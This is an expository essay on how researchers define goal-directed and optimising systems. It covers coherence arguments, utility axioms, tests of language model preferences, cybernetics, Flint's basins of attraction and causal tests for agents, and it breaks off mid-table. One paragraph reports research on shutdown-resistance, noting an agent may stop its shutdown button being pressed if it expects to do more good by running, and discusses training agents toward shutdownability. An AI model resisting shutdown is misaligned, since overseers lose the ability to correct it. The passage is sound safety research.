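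The claim that Shah and Ngo criticised comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* presents it as a prediction about heavily optimised agents. If people can easily predict that an agent will violate coherence in a way that leaves it worse off, a strong and general optimisation process should already have removed the violation.

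Wei Dai proposed giving this prediction content by counting two histories as the same outcome unless some optimisation process in our world is likely to distinguish between them. Presumably neither engineers nor natural selection will distinguish between the billion billion sequences the robot could perform, so all of them count as one outcome. This rules out the trivial utility function, which gives 1 to a single sequence and 0 to the rest. But a constant function still makes twitching as good as anything else, so Dai's proposal also needs a limit on how indifferent a utility function can be between outcomes.

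Vanessa Kosoy granted Shah's mathematical point but thought he had misidentified Yudkowsky's claim. As she reads them, coherence arguments start from an agent with a goal and show that expected utility is the right model of how it pursues that goal. She agreed that this tells researchers little until they restrict the utility functions. She concluded that they should look for better assumptions, because she expects that only goal-directed systems can make the long, complicated plans that matter most.

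Another defender argued that training supplies the restriction. If a training process rewards results, a system that makes circular trades gets less reward than one that doesn't, so training should eliminate the tendency to make them. Shah had not denied this. He expects people to build goal-directed systems, but his reasons are facts about people and training methods, which could have been different and which people can partly control. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "coherence" means. If it already implies caring about results in the world, then coherent agents have goals, but we need a separate reason to expect agents to care about such results.

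Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim, that coherence changes how likely various behaviours are even if it rules none out. In the same way, a wet street makes rain more likely even though a burst pipe could also explain it. How far coherence shifts the odds depends on what we expected beforehand. If we already think that agents mostly care about things like food, money and territory, we should expect pressure towards coherence to make their pursuit of those things more consistent, but if we consider every utility function over histories equally likely, we should expect most coherent agents to look like the twitching robot.

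### Would capable agents satisfy the axioms?

Elliott Thornley doubts that capable agents must satisfy the axioms in the coherence arguments at all, whereas Shah objects that the axioms are too easy to satisfy. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley finds that none of the theorems people usually cite shows that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility is liable to choose a *dominated* strategy. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

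Thornley's main target is Completeness. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. To find out whether it is indifferent, we add a dollar to the egg. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but an extra dollar may not settle the choice between the egg and the album. In that case the agent has a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete. No utility function over these prizes can represent them, because it would have to give the album the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, although the agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

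This is compatible with Shah's claim that all behaviour maximises some utility function, because Shah and Thornley address different questions. Shah fits a utility function to an agent's behaviour after the fact, so the function can reward each arbitrary choice between egg and album. Thornley asks about the agent's preferences over a fixed set of prizes, including how those preferences respond when someone adds or removes a dollar.

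There is a money pump for Completeness too. Suppose the agent has the egg, swaps it for the album, and then trades the album and a dollar to get the egg back. It had no preference between the options in either swap, but it is now a dollar worse off. Thornley replies that the agent need not make both swaps. It can follow the rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once it has given up the egg, it keeps the album. He proves that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later.

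*Why not subagents* argues the opposite, that any agent that avoids dominated strategies maximises a utility function. Thornley objects that its argument considers only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, in which the agent compares each offer with its current option and ignores what it has previously turned down. An agent that follows Thornley's rule might still find fewer and fewer options acceptable, until it acts just as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* argues that repeated choice does not shrink the set of acceptable options when the agent knows which possibilities it faces, even if it is uncertain which will occur. When the agent is unaware of some possibilities, the set can shrink, but only to a limited extent.

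Whether real agents will come to satisfy the axioms also depends on how strong the pressure to do so is. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that competition may select for agents that fit the model of maximising an objective, even if nobody designed them that way. It also calls the model's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback, because calculating exactly over all possible courses of events would take far too much computation. Dai listed other reasons why highly optimised agents could remain incoherent. They may meet situations unlike any they were optimised for, removing an inconsistency may be worse for them than keeping it, or their designers may want them inconsistent.

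Company boards show that competition doesn't always remove such inconsistencies. Suppose three directors vote on where to open an office. From best to worst, the first ranks the options Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam; the second, Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff; and the third, Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok. By two votes to one, the board prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, so its preferences form the same cycle as the traveller's. Boards still vote by majority because few dealers can exploit the cycle and the method has other advantages.

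### Evidence from language models

Economists have begun to test AI systems for preferences that a trader could exploit. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had language models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks, and estimated twelve models' attitudes to risk. The models had to answer immediately with a single label such as A or B. Their choices were transitive, or very nearly so, and they avoided investments that offered less return for more risk. A trader would therefore find it hard to exploit them with a simple cycle of trades in this setting.

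The models did worse when the presentation changed. Moving an investment to a different place in the menu could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two over the other. (This violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence.) These effects mostly changed the strength of a preference, not its direction, so they affected choices only when two options were nearly equal in value.

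The experiment provides little evidence about preferential gaps, because Buchanan and Foster scored a model as complete if it gave one of the labels on the menu. A model with a gap would have passed by picking a label arbitrarily. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the data that developers use to align AI systems. The people who supply the data must say which of two answers they prefer, and can't report that they are incomparable.

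Some researchers want to deliberately create gaps in an agent's preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would compare two ways of spending an hour, but would have no preference between running for one hour and running for two, and so might not resist a shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried this with reinforcement learning agents and language models, using a reward function that penalises repeatedly choosing the same length and so encourages random choice between lengths. But an indifferent agent might also choose at random. Testing for a gap would require making one length slightly more attractive and seeing whether the agent still chooses at random.

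*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an earlier argument by Thornley. The argument assumes, among other things, that an agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from later choices. Such an agent will prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button if it expects to do more good by continuing to run, and will bring about its own shutdown if it expects to do more good that way. We can't predict which it will do from these conditions alone, without also knowing what it regards as good and what it expects to happen.

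### Three ways to restrict the utility function

Utility maximisation becomes informative if we restrict which utility functions count as goals. For example, we could require utility to be the sum, over the minute, of values that depend only on where the robot's arm is at each moment. If left is worth 1 per second and right is worth 0, a robot that holds its arm on the left scores 60, while the twitching robot scores 31. If the values are swapped, the twitching robot scores 29, while holding its arm on the right would score 60. Twitching is therefore the best policy only if left and right are worth the same, and if we don't count indifference as a goal, the twitching robot has no goal.

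This works only if the description of each moment leaves out the time. If it included the time, we could assign 1 to "left at second one", 1 to "right at second two" and so on, which would restore the trivial utility function. The restriction also admits a robot whose arm has jammed on the left, since it scores the maximum of 60, and excludes the musician, whose goal depends on the order of the notes. The observer has to choose variables that suit the case, as MacDermott and colleagues do in their measure of goal-directedness.

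Another approach is to penalise complicated utility functions, as Campolo did with rewards in the maze. The trivial function for the twitching robot fails this test because it has to contain all 60 coin tosses. Fernandez's reply to Shah similarly focuses on whether utility maximisation is the best and simplest explanation of what a system does, not merely a possible one. A complexity penalty alone would still count the jammed arm as pursuing a goal, because "it wants its arm on the left" is very short. Orseau and colleagues exclude it by comparing agents with devices, since "its arm is stuck on the left" is just as short.

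Physics arguably imposes such a penalty anyway. If a robot receives one yes-or-no observation per second, and its policy assigns an arbitrary swing to every possible sequence of observations, then after five minutes there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences. That is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store such a table, so any real system must follow some shorter rule. But a short rule need not involve a goal, since the twitching robot's rule is a list of 60 entries that fits into eight bytes.

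We can also require one utility function to fit a system's behaviour in many environments. Suppose a bell rings in one room whenever the robot's arm swings to the left, and in a second room whenever it swings to the right. A robot that could tell the rooms apart and had the goal of ringing the bell would move differently in each. The twitching robot works through the same list of movements in both rooms and rings the bell 31 times in one and 29 times in the other. The jammed arm rings the bell in the first room and never in the second. Ringing the bell is therefore not the goal in either case.

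Requiring the utility function to fit the robot's behaviour in many environments does not help if the function may refer to the robot's own movements. "Perform this list of swings" fits equally well in every room, as does Shah's copy of the policy, so we must also limit the function's variables or complexity. Varying the environment can still distinguish the twitching robot from one that wants to twitch for as long as possible. The two might behave identically for a minute on a table, but if someone reached for the battery, a capable robot that wanted to keep twitching would have a reason to protect it, while the robot with the list would keep swinging its arm until the power ran out.

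### Five properties of goal-directed systems

These restrictions match some of what people already expect of goals. Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed the writing on goal-directedness by philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers, and extracted five properties that a definition should account for. The table applies them to the twitching robot, using the utility function that copies its policy.

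| Property | What it requires | Twitching robot |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Some utility functions do not count as goals | Fails, since any policy has a utility function of this kind |
| Explainability | The goal predicts behaviour better or more cheaply than a mechanical description | Fails, since the utility function contains the whole list |
| Generalisation | The system adapts to new situations in ways that serve the goal | Passes, since it earns full marks in every room |
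| Far-sightedness | The system takes the later consequences of its actions into account | Passes in form, since its score depends on the whole minute |
| Efficiency | The system wastes little effort in pursuing the goal | Passes, since no other policy scores higher |

The robot passes three of the tests only because we designed the utility function to fit its behaviour. If we give it a goal about the world, such as ringing the bell, it fails those three as well. It does not adapt when we move the bell, its list does not depend on consequences, and it rings the bell about as often as a robot that tosses a coin. We therefore have to restrict the goals first, because otherwise any behaviour can pass the tests for generalisation, far-sightedness and efficiency.

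Shimi, Campolo and Collman present the five properties as a summary of what others have written, and do not insist that a goal-directed system have all five. Far-sightedness comes almost entirely from writers on AI risk, who worry about systems that plan over long periods. Dennett would attribute a goal to a chess program that looks only one move ahead. Shah doubts that explainability matters to the case for AI risk.

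Behaviour can also be efficient without succeeding. A weak chess player who loses every game may still be trying to win, if the moves make sense given what the player understands. Shimi, Campolo and Collman therefore require only a minimal ability to reach the goal, enough for an observer to recognise it. The twitching robot does not meet even this standard for the goal of ringing the bell, because its movements do not depend on where the bell is.

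## When is a system steering towards a target?

Unlike the twitching robot, a mouse looking for cheese changes course when its surroundings change. Engineers, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to turn this difference into a definition, and their proposals rest mainly on three conditions. The first is that the system gets back on course after a *perturbation*, a disturbance from outside. The second is that it would act differently if its actions had different results, and the third is that all its parts serve the same goal. Five cases can test each condition: a ball in a valley, a bottle cap, a thermostat, a tree and a mouse. Most people are sure that the mouse has goals and the ball and cap don't, so a condition that implies otherwise needs a good defence.

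### Purpose as error correction

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and a goal. He and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

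Rosenblueth and colleagues count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. This definition is very broad. *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) points out that it counts a motionless object as behaving if other objects move around it. Rosenblueth and colleagues narrow it in two steps. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful in itself, but a clock and a gun are not. The clock was designed for a purpose, but its hands are not heading for any final position. The gun can hit a target, but someone can just as well fire it at random.

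The torpedo uses *negative feedback*. Signals from the ship show how far off course the torpedo is, and this error determines how it steers. A thermostat does the same with temperature. Feedback does not guarantee success, because a machine that corrects too strongly will overshoot and then overshoot further in the other direction. The paper compares this with a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

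Requiring behaviour to be active excludes the ball in the valley, since a ball pushed up the slope rolls back using energy from the push. But it also excludes soaring, which Rosenblueth and colleagues classify as passive because the energy stays in the moving air. Their reasoning would apply even to a bird gliding home to its nest.

They also waver on whether purpose requires feedback. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need it, yet they describe a snake striking at a frog so fast that nothing it sees can alter the strike once it has begun. If the frog jumps away, the snake misses, but it was still trying to catch the frog. So a system can have a goal without being able to correct each movement as it happens, though the snake may correct its error by striking again.

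### The marble in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for signs of a goal that do not depend on where the energy comes from. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains the two Nagel chose. A system shows *plasticity* if it can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes. It shows *persistence* if, within limits, it adjusts to events that would otherwise keep it from the goal. For example, a mammal's blood stays about 90 per cent water. If the animal drinks, its kidneys remove more water from the blood, and if it sweats, its muscles release more water into the blood.

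A marble in a bowl passes both tests. It reaches the bottom from any side and rolls back if nudged. So does a pendulum that comes to rest after a breeze sets it swinging. Bedau calls excluding such cases the *equilibrium problem*. Nagel tried to solve it by also requiring the variables governing the system to be independent, meaning that at any moment each could take any value, within limits, regardless of the others' values. The idea was that marbles and pendulums are too simple to have goals.

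Bedau goes through several versions of this requirement and finds a counterexample to each:

- If a system needs two independent variables, we can hang a pendulum from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature.
- If it needs two independent forces that restore it to the goal, we can make the pendulum's bob out of steel and put a magnet underneath, so that gravity and magnetism both pull it back.
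- If those forces must also be coordinated, the water in the blood no longer qualifies, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood and not to each other.

Nagel's last version required the correction to come from the way the system is built, not from laws of nature alone. He had in mind the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The arms spread as the engine speeds up, but only while they are connected to it. Bedau replies that the marble's return also depends on how its system is built, because the marble stops coming back if we smash the bowl.

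Taking an interest in where a marble ends up doesn't seem to give the marble a goal, and some undiscovered form of life may have goals that will never interest anybody. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to describe goals without mentioning value. One natural way to develop this is to say that a mammal benefits from having the right amount of water in its blood, while nothing is good or bad for a marble. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, derive a standard of this kind from how organisms maintain themselves. They treat goals as temporary states that an organism's behaviour tends towards and that help to maintain the organism. This excludes the marble, but apparently also the thermostat, which does nothing to maintain itself.

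### Testing for a controlled variable

Engineers have the more practical question of how to find out what a system is controlling. William Powers, who collected his papers on a feedback theory of human behaviour in *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), also proposed a test for this. The tester guesses which variable the system controls, predicts how much a perturbation would change that variable if nothing opposed it, and then applies the perturbation. If the variable changes much less than predicted, the tester looks for whatever is opposing the change and checks that the opposition stops when the system can no longer sense the variable.

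Suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 5 degrees outside, the heating must supply 1,500 watts on average to keep the room at 20 degrees. The outside temperature then drops to 0.

| | Average heating | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 1,500 watts | 20 degrees |
| After the drop, if the heating stayed the same | 1,500 watts | 15 degrees |
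| After the drop, with the thermostat working | 1,980 watts | 19.8 degrees |

Without opposition, the room would have cooled by 5 degrees, but it cools by only 0.2. The heater's extra 480 watts show what is opposing the change, and the opposition stops if someone disconnects the thermostat's sensor.

The test can also correct a wrong guess. Suppose a lamp next to the thermostat keeps its sensor 3 degrees warmer than the room. The sensor stays near 20 degrees while the room cools to about 17. So the thermostat was controlling the temperature of its own sensor, which normally matches the room's. *The Things We Do*, a book that builds on Powers's theory, explains purpose as varying one's actions to control their consequences despite unpredictable disturbances. Its example is a car's cruise control, which varies the throttle on hills to keep the speed constant.

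Whether the ball in the valley appears to be controlled depends on how we interpret "if nothing opposed it". In a steady wind, the ball comes to rest a little way up the slope. If we include gravity in the calculation, we predict exactly this and have nothing left to explain. Someone who leaves gravity out will expect the ball to roll away, and may conclude that the valley is controlling its position. The ball has no separate part that senses where it is, whereas the thermostat has a sensor that we can remove while leaving the room, the walls and the heater as they were.

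### A wide basin and a small target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimisation for a whole physical system, such as a room and its thermostat, without requiring a separate controller. A *configuration* is one complete arrangement of the system's parts. An *optimising system* tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, to one in a much smaller set, the target, and continues to do so despite perturbations.

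One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly moves x a small step downhill on the curve (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2. If the first guess is 1, the slope is −4, and with a step size of 0.001 the next guess is 1.004. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the slope is 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the program still ends at about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after being changed this way while running.

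Every basin has an edge, beyond which the system does not reach the target. Flint includes every number the computer can represent in this program's basin, but the basin is smaller than that. Starting from −3, the program ends at −1.414. Starting from 100, its first step overshoots to about −3,899, and its later guesses get further and further away.

The ball in the valley is a weak optimising system by this definition. It returns to the bottom if someone moves it, but not if someone turns it into a cube or puts a barrier across the slope. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, which depends on how many kinds of perturbation a system can withstand and how large they can be. The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could disable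 it.

A tree steers towards its target more robustly than many machines do. Its target is the set of all configurations in which it is fully grown, however its branches are arranged. If someone moves the soil, strips some leaves or saws off a branch, the tree will grow into a different shape but will still reach the target, and it may grow back even from a stump. A satellite pushed out of its orbit, by contrast, stays in the new one, so it is not an optimising system with the original orbit as its target.

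Flint gives two more ways to compare such systems. *Duality* is the extent to which we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase is easy to separate from the vase, but no part of a tree makes the rest of it grow. *Retargetability* is the extent to which a microscopic change could give the system a new target. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory would send the vase somewhere else, but to give a tree differently shaped leaves, we would have to change the DNA in all its cells. A thermostat is easy to retarget because it has a dial, but to retarget the ball we would have to reshape the valley.

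### The bottle cap

Flint was partly responding to a problem with several definitions of optimisation. They count a system as optimising some quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Filan objects in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* that the cap on a bottle of water would then be optimising the amount of water in the bottle, because the water would evaporate or spill without it. But the cap is only a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay in.

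Someone might object that the cap is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser, the comparison Orseau and colleagues make between devices and agents. Filan therefore gives a second example that is harder to describe, his liver. The liver isn't trying to make him rich, but he would soon earn nothing if it stopped working, and given how the rest of his body works, it could hardly do more for his bank balance than it does now.

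The capped bottle is not an optimising system under Flint's definition. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so it never moves from a larger set of configurations to a smaller one. If someone moves a drop outside, nothing brings it back.

A researcher at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory objected that this answer depends on choosing a convenient basin. Suppose the bottle stands in a sealed room and has a powered cap that lets water molecules in but not out. (Without power, such a cap would violate the second law of thermodynamics.) Eventually all the water in the room ends up in the bottle. If the basin contains only configurations with the water already inside, this bottle fails the definition just as an ordinary one does, although it behaves very differently. We can address the objection by including configurations with water outside the bottle and seeing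 what happens to it. The ordinary cap still fails, and that result no longer depends on choosing a convenient basin.

A reader of Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and a determination to stay on. It may look like an ordinary cap until someone tries to remove it. The ordinary cap keeps the water in under a narrow range of conditions, while the superintelligent one does so even against opponents trying to remove it. Another reader proposed that an optimiser must be able to sense the state of something, have at least two ways to affect it, and choose between them according to what it senses. An ordinary cap doesn't meet these conditions because it senses nothing and can do only one thing.

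This proposal also explains why a liver does not optimise its owner's income, since the liver responds to the blood but not to the bank account. Flint instead rejects the question of whether the liver is what optimises, and compares it to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing" the orbiting. For Flint, the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and the liver is one of many parts it needs. Filan replied that a liver clearly is an optimiser, because it keeps various things in the body stable, and that he had only denied that it optimises his income.

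Filan wanted a definition that would help people who train a neural network find out, before running it, whether they have unknowingly created a system that pursues a goal of its own. Flint's definition doesn't help with that, because applying it requires knowing how the system behaves. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that he still knew of no definition based on a system's internal workings that avoided his counterexamples.

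### Is this only an attractor?

In mathematics, an *attractor* is a set of states towards which a system tends from many starting points. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in a review of Flint's essay that Flint's definition is essentially that of an attractor, and that the phrase "despite perturbations" adds nothing. If a perturbation leaves the system inside the basin, the system will move towards the target anyway.

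Flint had acknowledged the connection. *Defining optimization*, a page by agent foundations researchers, accepts that simple systems with attractors are optimisers, but calls them boring and focuses on agents. This position is consistent, but it leaves the equilibrium problem unsolved. On this view, the ball in the valley steers towards its target in the same sense as the mouse, and we need another word for what only the mouse does.

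The size of the basin doesn't help much to separate them. A program that keeps setting a 64-bit number to zero brings about 18 billion billion starting values to a single result, but the task is trivial. Some goals also have no target of this kind. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster at any speed, so no set of configurations counts as the target. Flint considered replacing the target with a ranking of configurations, but worried that any system would fit some ranking, just as the twitching robot fits some utility function.

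Requiring a system to return to its path towards the target after a perturbation may also exclude too much. A program can find the lowest point of some curves in a single step by solving an equation, so it never has a guess that someone could overwrite. Flint replied that programs that appear to work in one step usually have to repeat some calculation along the way, for example to find a square root. The reader who raised the objection answered that these repetitions solve only a smaller problem within the original one.

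Kosoy's main objection was that the definition leaves out learning. In her view, an agent must be able to steer towards a result in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this requirement, the risks from optimisation would include pandemics, because bacteria spread, and runaway global warming, because temperatures rise. These need very different responses from the risks posed by a system that learns how to get round obstacles.

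### What if actions had different results?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a condition that comes closer to what Kosoy wanted. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. For example, a mouse goes right because going right gets it cheese. If going left got it cheese instead, and the mouse knew this, it would go left.

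Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability p it moves the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q and otherwise on the left. If p is 0.75 and q is 0.9, a mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

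The first term covers arriving on the right and finding cheese there, and the second covers slipping to the left and finding it there. Choosing left gives 0.30. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes p, q or both.

| p (moves as chosen) | q (cheese on the right) | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
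| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows the probabilities will choose right in the first and last cases and left in the other two. A mouse that simply likes the right will choose right in all four. Both choose right in the first case, so we can't tell them apart from that case alone.

To describe such experiments, Kenton and colleagues separate two kinds of variable. *Object-level variables* describe what happens on one occasion: which way the mouse chooses, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. *Mechanism variables*, here p, q and the mouse's decision rule, determine how the object-level variables depend on each other. If someone moves the cheese once without the mouse knowing, only an object-level variable changes, and the mouse has no reason to behave differently. If someone changes q for every trial, the mouse can learn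 this from experience and change its rule. An arrow from q to the decision rule represents this response.

The mouse's rule also depends on its position, p, so the mouse may care about position as well as cheese. The experimenter can test this by breaking the link between the two, for example by delivering cheese at random wherever the mouse is. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in p, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. A second check is to make the mouse's choice irrelevant, for example by moving the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. Its rule should then stop responding to the cheese's location.

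This condition excludes systems that just happen to do the right thing. Suppose a rock lodged in a pipe is exactly the right size to block it. No other size would reduce the flow more, so "minimise the flow of water" describes the rock perfectly. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size and water would get past. The bottle cap fails for the same reason. Kenton and colleagues see this as an advantage over the method of Orseau and colleagues, which looks only at what a system actually does. The Kenton method also works for a mouse with just two options, whose policy is already so short that describing it in terms of a goal wouldn't make it shorter.

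If someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was below 20 degrees, and the room would get colder and colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so by itself it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling device, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. The thermostat together with the process that designed it does adapt, and Kenton and colleagues count this larger system as an agent. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

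They say the same of most AI systems that learn by reinforcement. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the policy generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but training with that change would have produced a different policy. There can be exceptions, such as the minimax player of noughts and crosses, which adapts to new rules without retraining.

Trees resemble thermostats in this respect. A young tree bends towards the light and will change direction if someone moves the lamp, but this is the same policy responding to a new observation. To change the consequences of bending, we would have to dim the lamp whenever the tree leaned towards it. A single tree would presumably keep leaning, but over many generations natural selection might favour trees that didn't, so the tree passes the test only if we include its evolution. Including the history of the ball in the valley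 makes no difference, because nothing shaped the ball or the valley according to where the ball would end up.

It isn't always clear where a policy ends and its adaptation begins. We could give the thermostat a chip that checks every hour whether switching on the device warms the room, and reverses the wiring if it doesn't. The improved thermostat passes the test by itself. But we could describe the old circuit and the chip as one fixed policy that takes into account what happened in previous hours. A mouse's ability to learn is part of a fixed policy in this sense too. To apply the test, we therefore have to decide which changes count as new observations and which as new consequences.

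The results also depend on which variables we include in the model. If we leave out the cheese and include only the mouse's position, the method will identify position as what the mouse cares about. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right agents and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can change every mechanism in a way the agents know about. They also show that the method wrongly treats a human and a robot as one agent if the two share the same utility function.

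### Do all the parts serve one goal?

A system can contain goal-directed parts without having a goal of its own. Suppose a room has a heater that runs below 22 degrees and an equally powerful air conditioner that runs above 18. On a cold day the room cools to about 18 degrees, and on a hot day it warms to about 22. In between, both machines run and cancel each other out. The room reliably stays within this range, so it has a target in Flint's sense, but neither machine is set to keep it there. Attributing a separate goal to each machine is more accurate.

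Biologists face this question when they treat an organism as an agent. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes how they explain evolved traits as means to an overall goal of survival and reproduction. For example, they may say that female rats kill malformed offspring because the mothers know the offspring won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Okasha argues that such talk makes sense only if the organism has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to a single goal. If some traits worked against others, we could still attribute goals to the organism's parts, but not one goal to the whole organism.

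Mice satisfy this condition only approximately. Some house mice carry a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype. A male with one copy passes it to 90 per cent or more of his offspring, instead of the usual half, because it disables the sperm that don't carry it. Males that inherit two copies are sterile, and many versions of the t haplotype kill embryos that have two. The t haplotype therefore spreads at the expense of the mouse's reproduction. But the mouse's legs, eyes and stomach still work together closely enough for us to predict where it will look for food.

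Even when traits do work together, the goal they served in the past may not be what the organism is pursuing now. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light show that they move to keep the brightness around them roughly constant, even in a laboratory tank with no predators. The behaviour probably evolved because of a benefit that went along with brightness, such as avoiding predators. Okasha therefore distinguishes the *goal* of the behaviour, constant light, from its *function*, safety.

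Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. For most of their history that was the sea, but on a beach near a town they may head for the street lights and die. Evolution gave them a way of behaving that used to serve reproduction, and they follow it even where it no longer does. They are not trying to maximise their reproduction and miscalculating. Evolutionary biologists distinguish more generally between organisms that carry out their adaptations and organisms that pursue fitness as such. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, natural selection changes the policy when its consequences for reproduction change, but an individual turtle does not.

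A history of selection isn't enough to give behaviour a goal, either. The biologist Ernst Mayr defined goal-directed processes as those that follow an evolved program towards an endpoint. Nagel objected that the knee reflex also follows such a program, and hardly anyone would say the reflex has a goal.

### What each condition is good for

Mayr and Nagel both assumed they knew which processes were goal-directed and only needed a definition to match. Okasha questions this, and points out that "goal-directed" is not a technical term in most of biology. The five cases support his doubts, because the three conditions sort them differently.

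| | Returns after a perturbation | Adapts if actions have different results | Parts serve one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, if the perturbation is small | No | Has no parts that work towards a goal |
| Bottle cap | No | Only together with its designers | Has no parts that work towards a goal |
| Thermostat | Yes | Only together with its designers | Yes |
| Tree | Yes | Only together with natural selection | Mostly |
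| Mouse | Yes | Yes, if it can learn about the change | Mostly |

Robustness is enough to predict where a system will end up. If we know that the ball is in the valley, we can predict that it will reach the bottom without knowing who may push it on the way or whether it has a goal. But a system can have a goal without being robust. The snake can't correct its strike, and the mouse on the ice misses the cheese three times in ten even when it makes the best choice.

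Explaining an action by its expected results requires the second condition. When we say that the mouse went right to get the cheese, we imply that it would have gone left if it had known the cheese was on the left. Adaptation is therefore plausibly necessary for being an agent, as long as we state which system we mean. A thermostat is wired as it is to keep the room warm, but the design process would have adapted, not the thermostat. Under the assumptions of Kenton and colleagues, adapting to changed consequences is also sufficient to identify what a system is trying to bring about.

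Unity is necessary to attribute one overall goal to a large system such as an organism or a company. It is not sufficient, since all the parts of a clock work together without steering towards any final position. We don't need unity to explain a single piece of behaviour. For example, a mouse that carries the t haplotype takes the same route to the cheese as any other mouse.

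## Can the predictive value of a goal be measured?

A mouse that reaches the cheese eight times in ten fits the description "it wants cheese" better than one that reaches it six times in ten. Robustness, adaptation and unity don't measure how much better. To measure that, we need a baseline to compare the goal with, and people have tried a randomly chosen outcome, a machine with fixed reactions, and a randomly chosen action.

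### How small a target did it hit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the simplest measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). We rank all possible outcomes by how much we think the system prefers them, count those at least as good as the one it reached, and divide by the number of all outcomes. The *optimisation power*, in bits, is

OP = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose a mouse is in a room of 32 by 32 squares with cheese on one of them, and wants to be as near the cheese as possible. If it ends up on the cheese, it has reached the best of 1,024 outcomes, which is 10 bits. If it stops on one of the eight squares around the cheese, nine outcomes are at least as good, which is 6.8 bits.

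These figures depend on treating each square as one outcome. The table shows how they change if we count outcomes differently, even though the mouse still walks to the cheese every time.

| What we count | Share at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 squares | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
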